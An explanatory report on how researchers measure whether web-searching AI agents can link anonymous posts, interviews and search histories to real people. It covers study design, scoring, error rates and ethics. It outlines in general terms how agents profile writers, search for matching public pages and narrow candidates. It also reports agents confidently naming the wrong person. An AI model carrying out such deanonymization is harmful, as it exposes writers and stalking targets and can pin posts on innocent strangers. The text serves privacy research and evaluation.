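# Evaluating web-searching AI agents for deanonymization and stalking capability

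## What is deanonymization, and what do AI agents change about it?

Deanonymization, which many papers call re-identification, means linking an anonymous or pseudonymous text, account or image to a specific real person. For decades, statisticians, journalists and investigators did this work one database or one target at a time. AI agents are language models that work in steps and can call tools such as web search. They can now do part of this work unaided, and researchers have begun to measure how much.

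Anonymous text has no name attached, while pseudonymous text appears under an invented name, such as a forum handle, which links everything its owner has posted under it. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) reserves "anonymous" for data that nobody can link or manipulate to identify the person with confidence. It calls data "de-identified" if only the names, addresses and phone numbers have been removed. By this stricter standard, much of what people post anonymously online is only de-identified.

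### How harmless details add up

In this invented example, a forum user called "greylag" lives in a city of 500,000 people and has posted for three years without giving her name. The counts below are also invented.

| What greylag posts | What a reader concludes | People who still fit |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints about a tram line | Lives in the city | 500,000 |
| Stories about night shifts with blood samples | Works in a hospital laboratory | 600 |
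| A remark about her maternity leave | Is a woman | 400 |
| A joke about turning forty this year | Is 40 | 10 |
| A memory of lambing season at home | Grew up on a sheep farm | 2 |
| Nerves before a choir concert | Sings in an amateur choir | 1 |

Each of these details is a quasi-identifier, meaning that it names nobody but narrows the set of possible people when combined with others. (Sweeney used the term for the whole combination.) Rare details narrow the set most. Going from 500,000 people to one takes about 19 halvings, or 19 bits of information. Greylag's job alone supplies nearly ten of those bits, while her sex supplies less than one. A reader can't simply multiply national averages together, because local populations differ. Sweeney described an Illinois ZIP code that was mainly a retirement community and had fewer than twelve residents under 65, so a birth year that would be unremarkable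 elsewhere came close to singling a person out there.

A reader who works out from greylag's posts that she is forty and works in a laboratory is doing attribute inference. Showing that she also owns a knitting account on another site is account linking, even if nobody learns who she is. Deanonymization requires a name, which the table does not contain, so the reader needs a second source, perhaps a choir's web page that lists its members and their jobs. *Broken Promises of Privacy*, a 2010 law review article by Paul Ohm, describes re-identification the same way, as linking anonymized records to outside information.

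### Hospital records, search logs and movie ratings

Sweeney's outside source was the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which she bought for twenty dollars. It gave each voter's name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex. A state agency had released the hospital records of state employees with the names removed but the ZIP codes, birth dates and sexes intact. As Ohm recounts, Sweeney used the voter list to find the governor's records. Six people in Cambridge shared his birth date, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his ZIP code.

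She then estimated from 1990 census data that one could single out 87% of Americans this way, or 216 million of 248 million people. Using the town instead of the ZIP code lowered the estimate to 53%, and using the county lowered it to 18%.

Sweeney's 87% figure is still widely quoted, but it is probably too high. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, could not reproduce it. He found 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000, and had too little information about Sweeney's method to explain the gap. His number is safer to use because he described his own method in full. A simple calculation gives a similar result. If *n* people in a ZIP code share a sex and a birth year, and birthdays are spread evenly over the year, the chance that a given person shares a birthday with none of the others is (364/365)^(*n*−1). For the median American under fifty, *n*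 is about 200, which gives 58%. Golle also found that sex, ZIP code and year of birth, without the day and month, single out only 0.2% of the population.

The AOL case involved search queries rather than a table of demographics. In August 2006 the internet company published some twenty million queries that 650,000 users had made over three months, for researchers to use. It replaced each username with a number, so anyone could still see which queries came from the same person. Within days, two *New York Times* reporters had found one of the users, a woman in Georgia. She had searched for tradespeople in her town, home sales in one subdivision and several people with the same surname. The reporters guessed what her queries implied and followed up the leads. AOL dismissed the researcher responsible and his supervisor, and its chief technology officer resigned.

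Two months after the AOL release, Netflix, then a DVD rental service, published about 100 million movie ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) describes an algorithm that scores every record by how well it fits a few known facts about what somebody watched, giving more weight to movies that few people rated. The algorithm accepts the top record only if its score is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the second-highest, and otherwise reports no match. Eight ratings with dates accurate to within two weeks were enough to single out 99% of records, even if two of the ratings were wrong. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68%.

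These percentages measure how distinctive the records are to someone who already knows a little about the subscriber, not how many subscribers were named. To attach names to records, Narayanan and Shmatikov used public profiles on IMDb, the Internet Movie Database, whose terms of service limited them to a sample of a few dozen. Two profiles matched, and for one of them the best record scored 28 standard deviations above the next-best. That is very strong statistical evidence, but they had no independent way to confirm either match, and they presented the work as a proof of concept.

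### Practical obscurity

None of this did much harm to people like greylag. Sweeney joined two tables that had three columns in common, and Netflix and IMDb ratings both consist of a title, a score and a date. Greylag's facts are scattered through three years of ordinary prose, and her age appears only in a joke. Somebody had to read all her posts and check the leads, as the reporters did with the AOL queries. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) argue that two decades of such research left pseudonymous accounts largely unaffected because attacks without structured data took skilled manual effort, which investigators saved for high-value targets.

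This protection is usually called practical obscurity. Finding the person is possible but takes too much effort. In 1989 the U.S. Supreme Court applied the phrase to rap sheets, the government's compiled records of a person's arrests and convictions, and held that a private citizen has a strong privacy interest in keeping them obscure. The entries themselves had some limited public availability, but according to guidance from the Justice Department, the Court protected the compilation because the information was otherwise hard to obtain. In *On the Right to Obscurity*, the legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog calls obscurity the most common and least appreciated form of privacy, and argues that it lets people speak without fear that everything they say could be used against them.

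Obscurity protects people only while a search takes more effort than the searcher is willing to make. According to an essay from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2013), determined searchers with the right tools always get through, but the effort deters less committed ones. Reducing that effort therefore weakens the protection, even without new search techniques.

### From guessing attributes to naming people

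Language models first removed the need for a human reader. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) hand-labeled 520 public Reddit profiles, containing 5,814 comments, for eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. They then asked nine models to guess these attributes from the comments alone. GPT-4 did best, with a correct first guess 85.5% of the time and the correct answer among its top three guesses 95.2% of the time. It was most accurate on sex (97.8%) and least accurate on income (62.5%), and it scored 86.2% on location, which it had to supply in free text.

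One of their examples is a commuter who complains about waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic maneuver particular to Melbourne. Clues like this can remain after the obvious ones are deleted, which is why GPT-4 still identified the location correctly about 55% of the time after a commercial tool had removed every place name it detected.

This test used the labelers' answers as the correct ones, and only those they felt at least quite certain about. The accuracy figures therefore measure how closely a model agrees with a careful human reader on facts that a human could find.

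Staab and colleagues did not try to name anyone, but they pointed out that someone could look up the inferred location, sex and age in public records such as voter rolls. Golle's numbers suggest that this is less effective than it sounds. Posts tend to reveal a city and a rough age, seldom a ZIP code and a full date of birth, and those coarser details single out almost nobody. The combination of laboratory and choir identifies greylag, but voter rolls don't record either.

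A web-searching agent can use such details. It builds a profile from the posts, guesses who the writer might be or where such a person would leave a public trace (a staff page, a concert program, a story in the local paper), and searches accordingly. It compares the people it finds with the posts, drops those who conflict with them, and searches again with what it has learned. Finally, it either gives a name with the evidence for it or abstains, meaning it gives no name because the evidence is too weak. Abstaining is different from refusing, where the model declines the task as harmful.

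Knowing when to abstain is harder on the open web than it was with the Netflix data. Narayanan and Shmatikov had a fixed list of records, so they could delete the right one and check that their algorithm reported no match. An agent searching the web has no such list, and greylag may have left no public trace. Another laboratory worker with more of an online presence could then look like the best fit, and an overconfident agent would name her instead.

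### Cheaper, or more skilled?

According to Lermen and colleagues, AI agents change the cost of deanonymization. They write that their agents use the same signals a skilled investigator would recognize. The agents cost between $1 and $4 per profile. On test profiles whose owners had mostly never hidden their names, they identified 25% to 67% of the people (the recall), and 70% to 90% of the names they gave were correct (the precision). At that price, running them on 10,000 accounts would cost $10,000 to $40,000, regardless of how many people they identified. If a human investigator needed three hours per account, the same work would take one person about fifteen years full-time.

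Staab and colleagues also estimate that the models were 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper than labeling by hand, which took them roughly 112 hours, or 13 minutes a profile.

There is also some evidence of added skill. The human labelers needed to know which Reddit forum a comment came from to assign 51 of their labels, and GPT-4 got many of these right without that information. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, reran the Netflix attack with general-purpose agents. Given two imprecise ratings, GPT-5 picked the right record out of 1,000 in 79.2% of cases, against 56.0% for the classical algorithm. But that comparison was with an algorithm, and neither result shows a model finding someone a patient expert would have missed. The claim about cost is better supported. The distinction between cost and skill hardly matters for a searcher with no expertise,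 who can now buy some of the skill he lacks for a few dollars.

### Three aims

Who this affects depends on what the searcher starts with. Lermen and colleagues distinguish three situations, each with different likely users and victims.

The searcher may start with an account and want to know who runs it. This could be someone who wants to dox greylag (publish her identity so that others can harass her), a hospital manager who wants to know which employee complains about the night shifts, or a government looking for a critic. Police tracing a threat and journalists checking who is behind an influential account have the same aim. Whistleblowers, dissidents, and people who ask strangers about an illness they have not mentioned at work depend on this search failing.

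The searcher may instead know the person and want to find the hidden account. Lermen and colleagues give the example of a stalker, someone who pursues a particular person against that person's will. An employer vetting an applicant or a relative who suspects something would search the same way. Such a searcher often knows things that no web page contains. A former husband already knows about the sheep farm and the night shifts, and only has to recognize them when he sees them. The people at risk include those who have left a violent partner and look for advice under a pseudonym, and those who are open about their sexuality online but not with their families.

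The last aim is to link one account to another, which may never involve a name. Moderators want to know whether a banned user has returned under a new handle, advertisers want fuller profiles, and a harasser wants to keep following a target who has changed accounts to escape. The effects of linking accounts accumulate, though it can look like the mildest of the three aims. Ohm argues that every successful re-identification makes the next one easier. Narayanan and Shmatikov observed that once data is linked to a real identity, any new pseudonym linked to the same data also loses its anonymity. If greylag keeps a careful account for questions about her health and a careless one for choir news, the careful account stops protecting her once somebody links the two.

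## How can deanonymization be tested without exposing anyone?

To score an agent's answer, researchers need to know the right name, which they call the ground truth. For most anonymous texts, only the writer knows it. Researchers have ground truth only for people who published their names themselves, agreed to take part, or left enough traces for somebody to find them. Lermen and colleagues concede that people whose accounts have ground truth may never have cared about anonymity. Tests on such people will tend to overstate how many ordinary pseudonymous users an agent could identify.

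### Where the known names come from

The easiest people to test on are those who never hid their identity. Lermen and colleagues collected accounts on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, whose owners had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model then removed any detail that would lead straight to the owner in a web search, such as a personal website or a username. It kept details that would lead to someone else or to too many people, such as universities, local cafés and the names of colleagues. This method produces hundreds of profiles whose owners are known for certain, with little effort. But people who link an account to a résumé have no reason to be careful about what else they post there, and deleting the link afterward doesn't change their old posts. Lermen and colleagues say that these profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts.

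They also split the histories of individual Reddit users in two, discarded a year of comments between the halves so that shared news events would not reveal the match, and tested whether a system could match the halves. The test works for any active user, including one whose name nobody knows, so the sample can include thousands of people and the researchers never have to name anyone. However, it covers only account linking, and the halves come from people who were not trying to keep them apart. Greylag's careful health account and careless choir account would probably have less in common than two halves of one history.

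Another option is to generate fictional text about real people. *AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) used a language model to write 822 interviews based on public facts about real people, all of whom had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum. The researchers therefore knew the correct identities without using anything told to them in confidence. Thirty human judges tried to tell these interviews from real ones and were right 49.3% of the time, no better than chance. However, the interviews may not reveal a realistic amount about their subjects. The researchers instructed the model to include as many of each person's attributes as it naturally could, and about half appeared in the text. The identification rates partly reflect that instruction, since nobody knows how much a real interviewee would have revealed.

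Ko and colleagues invented the people in their benchmark, InferLink, as well. Each case consists of two tables of ten records with exactly one person in common. Testing on invented people can't hurt anyone, but the benchmark leaves out web search, which distinguishes agents from older methods.

Private archives come closer to real anonymous writing. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) used 15,136 anonymous peer reviews written for ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2020. One coauthor, who had been a program chair of the conference, ran every experiment on the reviews himself, under ethics approval, and never shared the reviews with the other coauthors. The reviewers had written under a promise of anonymity, and the conference's records show who wrote each review. But the reviewers all work in or near one field, and no outsider can repeat the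 test. An archive like this is also better suited to testing a model that works from memory than an agent with web search, because the agent's queries could send pieces of a confidential review to a search company.

Researchers can also test systems on people who consent. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) describes a test on 30 first authors from a computer science conference who had agreed by email. People reviewed every fact the systems extracted. Consent solves the ethical problem, but the sample can still be unrepresentative, since somebody hiding from a former partner is unlikely to answer such an email. The paper describes its sample as a "worst-case" environment because academics keep detailed and accurate public pages.

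The remaining approach is to attack real anonymous texts and check the results by hand. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, with some details redacted. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, had an agent search for the publications that scientists in these interviews seemed to be describing, and then compared the publications closely with the interviews. The agent was very confident in seven cases, and Li accepted six of them. No other approach uses more realistic text, but the true identities are not available to check against. Checking by hand can show that a person fits many details, but it can't rule out that someone else fits better. Li, Wen and Li (2026) acknowledge this limitation in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, where experts reviewed the identities for 53 transcripts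 but no participant confirmed them.

It is also unclear how many of the transcripts are traceable, so researchers cannot calculate a success rate. For data of this kind, Ko and colleagues report only a count of confirmed links. In one case, they could check the agent's answer against the group's membership because the chat logs came from their own group, with at most twelve possible users. Checking matches by hand also exposes the people in the data, which the other designs try to avoid, because a researcher who confirms a match learns who the person is.

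### Scoring the answers

Suppose an agent receives 100 texts whose writers can all be found. It names someone for 60 texts and abstains on the other 40. If 45 of the names are right, its recall is 45% (45 of the 100 findable writers) and its precision is 75% (45 of the 60 names).

An agent that guesses freely will have higher recall and lower precision than a cautious one, which makes the two hard to compare. If the agent attaches a confidence score to each name, researchers can discard the least certain names until the rest are reliable enough. For example, if a test has 100 targets and 36 of the 40 most confident names are right, precision is 90% and recall is 36%. That 36% is called recall at 90% precision. Lermen and colleagues could report this figure when they matched accounts against fixed lists, but they had only one precision figure and one recall figure for their web-searching agent.

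Scoring rules affect the measured success rate. On the ICML reviews, the best model in Desai and colleagues' test scored 50.2% when the name had to match exactly, and 55.5% when they accepted abbreviated first names and missing middle names. Li and colleagues count a success if any of the candidates an agent lists is the right person. This suits tests of anonymization tools, because a short list that includes the right person is already dangerous, but the score doesn't account for the other people on the list.

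Abstentions and refusals also need separate counts. When Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 of the Anthropic interviews, it gave no name for 22. They report refusals and abstentions as one figure, so a reader can't tell how often the agent failed to find the person and how often it declined to look.

### Why a wrong name is a harm

If an agent identifies the wrong laboratory worker as greylag, the person who asked can't tell. That woman receives the threats, or her manager disciplines her for complaints she never wrote, and she will find it hard to prove that an anonymous post isn't hers. The agent may also list details that fit her, which makes the mistake more convincing.

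Naming the wrong person is a common error. Wen and Li examined cases in which the right person appeared in the search results but the agent gave a different answer. In 81.6% of them, the agent named another specific person. They warn that a defense that misleads agents with false details can shift the harm to a stranger instead of preventing it. Recall does not measure how often an agent names the wrong person, so a test that reports only recall gives little information about danger.

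### When most people cannot be found

Precision depends on the agent, but also on how many of its targets can be found at all. Lermen and colleagues express this in a formula:

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of targets who can be matched. Among those targets, T is the rate of correct matches (recall) and M is the rate of wrong matches. F is the rate at which the system names someone when the target can't be matched, so every one of those names is wrong.

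Take an invented agent with T = 0.50, M = 0.02 and F = 0.01, and run it on 10,000 accounts.

| Share who can be matched (π) | Correct names | Wrong names for matchable people | Wrong names for unmatchable people | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5,000 | 200 | 0 | 96% |
| 10% | 500 | 20 | 90 | 82% |
| 1% | 50 | 2 | 99 | 33% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 0 | 100 | 5% |

The agent is equally good in every row. In the third row it wrongly names someone for only one in a hundred unmatchable accounts, but there are 9,900 of those accounts, so two of every three names it gives are wrong. To return to 90% precision there, F would have to fall to about 0.036%, or fewer than four wrong names among the 9,900. The agent would have to require stronger evidence before naming anyone, and it would then lose some of its 50 correct names.

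A test in which everyone can be found, such as the Hacker News test, belongs in the top row. The agent named the right person for 67% of accounts and the wrong person for about 7%, which gives 90% precision. Lermen and colleagues argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be the same for ordinary accounts, because a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrong more often there. Even if they are right, precision would be lower if fewer of the people could be found. If only one account in ten belonged to a findable person, and the agent gave a wrong name for 7% of the others, just under half of its names would be correct.

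Lermen and colleagues did include people with no match in their tests on fixed lists. They report that a system could still find 9% of matchable users at 90% precision if only one account in 10,000 had a match. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they had only 5,000 unmatchable accounts to test on. A single wrong name would put F at 0.02% and lower precision to about 4%, so the result depends on the system having made no such mistake. Even with no mistakes in 5,000 tries, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.06%. Lermen and colleagues note that the estimates vary a lot when matches are rare. Showing with 95% confidence that F is no higher than even the 0.036% in the invented example would require testing more than 8,000 unmatchable accounts without one wrong name.

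### Controls

An agent that gives the correct name may have remembered the person from its training, rather than found them by searching. Researchers call what a model remembers from training parametric knowledge. Running the same model without search shows how much it can do from memory, and Wen and Li did this with four of their models.

The agent may also have found a page that gives the answer away. Wen and Li removed every search result from the forum where their subjects had introduced themselves. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how such pages affect agents' scores on medical exam questions. In one older question set, agents could retrieve the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. Once an agent had found the answer, it was right more than 95% of the time, and the leaks raised overall scores by up to 4%. Many of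 the leaked answers were on forums and exam-preparation sites, so blocking the sites that host the test is not enough.

Deanonymization tests have the same weakness, since the original of a stripped profile may still be online with the person's name on it. Agents can also find the published test data instead of the person. When Wen and Li ran an agent over all 1,250 Anthropic interviews, 60 of its 124 confident finds in the first pass were the published dataset. A test that blocks pages measures how well an agent can infer an identity. A real stalker faces no blocked pages, so a test without blocking is closer to measuring how exposed the person is.

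If a text is newer than the model, the model can't have memorized it along with the author's name. Desai and colleagues argue that the text has to be newer than the model's release, because the knowledge cutoff that developers announce generally covers only the first stage of training. Even then, the model may have been trained on the author's earlier writing. Lermen and colleagues used Reddit comments that were probably in the training data, but argued that memory alone could not explain their results, because their systems did better when allowed to reason for longer. Desai and colleagues' findings weaken that argument, because reasoning also seems to help a model recall its training data. Without search, longer reasoning raised one model's accuracy from 8% to 38% on Reddit users who were slightly familiar to it.

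To measure uplift, or how much more someone achieves with the AI system than with existing tools, a test needs a baseline. *Profiling for Pennies* includes human searchers and models without search. Lermen and colleagues estimate, without a timed comparison, that their agent does in minutes what could take an investigator hours. They also note that they can't separate the model's contribution from the search engine's. Giving a person the same text, the same search engine and a fixed amount of time would help with both problems.

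Researchers should also save the search trajectory, the record of an agent's queries and the pages they returned. Wen and Li used these records to see whether an agent typed the person's name before any page showed it, which suggests the agent remembered the name, or only afterward, which suggests it found the name by searching. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping the records so that auditors can look for leaked answers.

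One run is not enough, because answers change from run to run. Desai and colleagues gave the same Reddit comments to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 five times. Its accuracy stayed between 29.9% and 31.1%, but only about a third of the comments got the same answer every time. Most of the changes were from one wrong name to another. For the real interviews, Wen and Li accept a match only if the same person comes up in at least three of four runs, which left 43 matches. This filter is sensible, but it can still accept a wrong match if the agent repeats the same mistake.

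Finally, a test should report the cost per target, because people's protection depends on how much effort a search takes. Li's attempts cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes each. The cost per correct name is more informative, and it depends on π. At Lermen and colleagues' price of $1 to $4 per profile, the invented agent above would spend $2 to $8 per correct name if everyone could be found. If only one person in a hundred could be found, it would spend $200 to $800. Only a third of the names it gave would then be right, and the searcher would still have to work out which ones.

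### Ethics review and what researchers withhold

University ethics boards reviewed most of these studies. ETH Zurich's board approved the work of Lermen and colleagues. The studies by Wen and Li and by Li and colleagues were classed as exempt, a US category for research that does not need full review, the latter because it reused existing data. The rules are lenient about existing data on the assumption that reusing it adds little risk, but these studies found that an agent can link a harmless-looking transcript to a named person and so expose their private opinions.

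Even with approval, researchers have many decisions to make. Lermen and colleagues chose not to test any truly pseudonymous Hacker News or Reddit account, and the only genuine anonymous texts they attacked were interviews that Li had already shown to be vulnerable. Desai and colleagues sent model providers the text of each review without names or other metadata, and scored everything on their own machines. For one open model, they used only hosting companies that keep no data.

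The day after Anthropic published the interviews, Li wrote to ask the company to take them down, at least temporarily, explain the risk to participants, and ask for their consent again. Some interviewees had doubted their own technical skills or criticized colleagues, and others had described uses of AI that might break their institutions' rules. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of raw transcripts and had been told to leave out identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". However, the interview script for one group included an assurance that nothing its members shared would be personally attributed to them. By January 8, 2026, Anthropic had clarified the dataset's description but left the interviews online.

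Most of the researchers withhold whatever would make an attack easy to copy. Lermen and colleagues published neither their code nor their processed data, because the data contains real profiles and the code would work just as well on people who are truly anonymous. Ko and colleagues could release InferLink because the people in it are fictional. Desai and colleagues published their prompts, arguing that anyone can already paste a text into a chatbot and ask who wrote it, but withheld the private reviews and the models' guesses.

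Secrecy makes results hard to check. Li confirmed six identities among a set of scientists and Ko's group confirmed six among the same set, but neither will name them, so nobody can tell whether they are the same six people. If they were, that would be useful evidence that the matches are right. But publishing the names would expose people and spoil the test, since later agents could look up the answers. Wen and Li are designing a hosted service that would let other researchers run evaluations under controlled access while keeping the interviews and names private. Outsiders could then compare models on the same cases, though they would have to trust Wen and Li that the answer key is correct.

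## Can an agent with web search name the person behind an anonymous text?

An agent searching the open web has no list of candidates, so the writer could be almost anyone, including someone with no public trace. Researchers tested agents on this task several times in 2026, using forum accounts, interviews, search histories and chatbot conversations. The agents often succeeded, though mostly with people whose working lives were already well documented online.

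### Forum accounts with the names removed

Lermen and colleagues started with 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model condensed each person's comments and stories into a profile of facts the user had stated or a reader could infer, such as age, career history and interests. The model then turned the profile into a search request without direct identifiers. The agent received only this request, not the user's posts.

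The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for 86. These published outcomes add up to 337, one short of the total. Precision was 90% (95% confidence interval 86% to 93%). At $1 to $4 per profile, each correct name cost roughly $1.50 to $6.

The same researchers ran the agent on two smaller groups of Reddit users. One group posted in academic forums under usernames that revealed their real names. The other had posted links to their LinkedIn profiles in a forum for software engineers to get feedback on their résumés.

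| Group | People | Right name | Wrong name | No name | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 86 | 67% | 90% |
| Reddit academics | 25 | 13 | 5 | 7 | 52% | 72% |
| Reddit career posters | 36 | 9 | 1 | 26 | 25% | 90% |

The career posters had been as open about their names as the Hacker News users, yet the agent found far fewer of them. Lermen and colleagues think this is because, without the direct identifiers, many of the career posters' comments covered general software engineering and mentioned no employer, project or qualification that would set the writer apart. The academics' profiles still contained research interests and institutions, a combination that few people share.

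The agent also misidentified a larger share of the academics (20%) than of the Hacker News users (7%) or the career posters (3%). This counts against the argument that the rate of wrong guesses on test accounts should carry over to ordinary ones. The groups are small, and the agent gave only 18 names for the academics, so its true precision on that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 88%. Still, the same agent's error rate differed across three groups of people who were all findable, so there is little reason to expect its rate on a fourth group to match any of them.

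For ordinary pseudonymous accounts, 67% is almost certainly too high. The users in the sample were not cautious, and their stripped profiles still included the names of institutions, which a careful person would avoid mentioning. The users' original Hacker News pages, with their links to LinkedIn, were also public, and Lermen and colleagues describe no step that kept the agent from opening them. The agent had no username or exact wording to search for, so these pages would have been difficult to find, but it could still have found them. Greylag, who has never named her hospital, is closer to the career posters than to the typical Hacker News user in the sample.

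### The Anthropic interviews

The main test on real anonymous text uses the 1,250 interviews that Anthropic conducted to try out Anthropic Interviewer, an AI tool for research interviews. Of the interviewees, 1,000 came from the general workforce, 125 were scientists and 125 worked in creative fields.

The scientists were the obvious people to look for because the AI interviewer opened by asking them to describe a recent research project from the first idea to the final output. Such projects often end in a publication with the researcher's name on it, and few share the same question, method and timeline. Northeastern University (2026) reports that Li, who teaches computer science there, had her first results within a day of the release.

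Li first had a model pick out the interviews that discussed published work, which left 24 of the 125. An agent then searched for the publications, ranked what it found, rated its confidence on a five-step scale, and noted what did and did not fit the interview. She repeated the search until no new match reached the top rating. She accepted six of the seven top-rated matches. In the seventh case, the interviewee's main project was probably still under review, and the agent had found earlier papers by mostly the same authors. Li thinks an agent could still identify this person, especially once the paper is published.

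Li linked six interviews to a publication, but she could name the speaker in only some of them. Some of the six matches were to a thesis or dissertation, which has a single author. A match to a jointly written paper shows only that the speaker is one of its authors, unless the interview also reveals which one.

Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on the 33 scientists who had talked about past research. It named 11 people. The researchers judged nine correct and rejected the other two because the transcripts contradicted those people's public records.

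Ko and colleagues confirmed six matches among the scientists and describe their agent's method in general terms. The agent used details of someone's working methods to identify a narrow research niche, collected publications from that niche, and dropped those whose subject fit but whose timeline or division of roles did not. In one case, it found matching abstracts using a distinctive way of analyzing data and a remark about releasing a reference resource. In another, an interviewee had explained a philosophy of research in nearly the same words as a public scholar profile. Ko and colleagues counted a case only if the agent arrived at one specific person, which is a stricter standard than Li's.

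The later studies covered all 1,250 interviews. In the first pass by Wen and Li, the agent confidently found 61 named people and three businesses. Another 60 confident finds were only the published dataset. When the researchers reran those 60, 11 produced a person, which brought the number of names to test by repetition to 72. Of these, 42 passed. One more match came from a separate run in which the agent looked for public works resembling those in an interview and was not asked who the speaker was. The total of 43 matches is 3.4% of the interviews.

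The agent therefore did not repeat about four in ten of its confident names when it tried again. These names are not all wrong, since an agent can find the right person once and miss them the next time. But a manager who acted on a single run would often have relied on a name the agent would not repeat. Wen and Li give the example of a freelance 3D character artist, a profile common enough that different runs can turn up different people.

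### Why the counts differ

| Study | Interviews searched | What counted as a match | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists who discussed published work | The publication described in the interview | 6 |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists who discussed past research | A person who fit, in the researchers' judgment | 9 |
| Ko and colleagues | The scientists | One specific person, with several clues and public evidence in support | 6 |
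| Wen and Li | All 1,250 | The same person in at least three of four runs | 43 |
| Li and colleagues | All 1,250 | A person or a small group, such as a paper's authors | 53 |

Northeastern University reported that Li had deanonymized 25% of the interviews, but that figure covers only the 24 she had selected because they mentioned publications. Her six matches are about 5% of all 125 scientists, and the nine from Lermen and colleagues are about 7%. None of these percentages is recall, because nobody knows how many of the scientists could be identified.

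The gap between 43 and 53 probably comes from different definitions of a match. Li and colleagues wanted transcripts known to be vulnerable so that they could test ways of protecting them, and narrowing a transcript to a short list of coauthors was enough for that purpose. Wen and Li required the same individual to come up repeatedly. The figures can't be added together, since the same scientists may appear in several of them.

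The five studies are also not fully independent, because Li is an author of three of them. The set of 53 came from applying her original method to the whole collection. The other two teams used their own agents. Ko and colleagues found public evidence to support each of their six matches, while Lermen and colleagues say that nobody can fully verify the accuracy of theirs.

Without confirmation from the interviewees, some matches are more believable than others. Li reports agreement on methods, procedures, outcomes, timelines and team make-up, as well as substantial overlap in technical vocabulary. If a dissertation fits in all these respects, it is hard to imagine a second person who fits equally well. A match based on a job title, a region and a few career details is much weaker, and the published accounts do not include a count of such matches.

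### Consent and redaction

Anthropic replied to Li that the participants had consented to the release of their transcripts. If the participants expected people to recognize them, the matches are weaker evidence about anonymity. Some may not have minded being recognized, like the Hacker News users who linked to their résumés. Anthropic had advised anyone who wanted to remain anonymous not to share identifying information, so those who shared a lot may have been the least concerned.

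That advice only works for people who can tell which details identify them. In several of the interviews that Li matched, no single answer identified the project, but the details that emerged through the AI interviewer's follow-up questions did so in combination. Wen and Li found that their agent's searches often drew on the first exchange, in which the interviewer asks about the participant's professional background, affiliation and areas of expertise. A participant who left out the name of a university could still have given the other searchable details.

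Li also worried about the precedent. Anthropic has since extended the interviews to users of its Claude chatbot, and it says it collects account data and timestamps along with the answers for sessions completed since March 23, 2026. In an earlier notice, which Li quotes, the company told users it might include "anonymized responses" in published findings, but after these studies it is hard to know how much privacy that would give them.

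### Search histories and chatbot conversations

Ko and colleagues also used the AOL search log of 2006. They kept histories of more than 200 queries that hinted at a location, and used a language model to discard any in which users seemed to have searched for their own names. (The paper reports about 1.6 million long histories, which can't be a count of users because AOL published the queries of only 650,000.) They then chose 40 of the remaining histories in which the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests kept recurring. The agent received only the queries and could search the web. It named ten people whose identities the researchers could corroborate by hand.

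Some of the ten had searched for business domains or licenses that also appear in public registries. Others had combined a profession or an institution with distinctive local habits, and others had looked up creative projects or competitions that left a public record. Long search histories can also include queries about illness, lawsuits, debts and family crises, and a match links all of these to a known person.

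In 2006, two reporters took several days to find one AOL user from their search history. About twenty years after the queries were typed, an agent found ten users from 40 histories, with archived web pages among the evidence it could draw on. The researchers picked those 40 for their rich clues, so the result is not a success rate for search histories in general, but it does show that old data can stay dangerous for decades.

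The other set of traces came from ChatGPT. Ko and colleagues had 1,916 sessions from their own group, and a model selected 30 conversations that touched on private matters, leaving out sessions that were mostly debugging or grammar correction. The researchers masked names, email addresses and file paths, and gave the agent all 30 conversations together so it could combine clues from different days. The agent identified one person. Location and affiliation gave a broad set of candidates, and the person's role and research topics narrowed it to a specific group or field. Hints about publications left only a few people, and the agent chose among them by comparing dated events in the chats with public career histories.

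One in 30 understates the risk, because the conversations came from at most a dozen people. The case is also a useful check on the agent's ability, since an agent choosing from everyone on the web would be very unlikely to pick a member of the group by luck. It is less certain that the agent named the right member. The researchers had no record of who wrote which conversation, so any member it named would have looked correct. For most of the other conversations, the agent could only narrow the writer down to a broad group of candidates.

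### Who can be found

Even after allowing for every caveat, some of this evidence shows that agents can start from redacted prose, with no list of candidates, and name a specific person for a few dollars or less. It is very unlikely that the dissertation matches, the corroborated identifications of AOL users and the ChatGPT case are all wrong. The studies can't be used to estimate an identification rate for ordinary pseudonymous writers, since none of them tested people known to be hiding.

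The results suggest that scientists are the most exposed. In the interviews, Wen and Li confirmed the identities of a larger share of scientists than of the other two groups, and of only three of the 125 people in creative fields. The agent mostly used academic sources to find scientists, and professional and business sites to find people in the general workforce. People were findable when a public page described the same work they had described anonymously. A researcher who discusses an unusual method almost always has such a page, while a software engineer who complains about job interviews may not. Greylag's only such page may be her choir's member list, so her safety depends on whether the choir puts it online and whether an agent searches for it.

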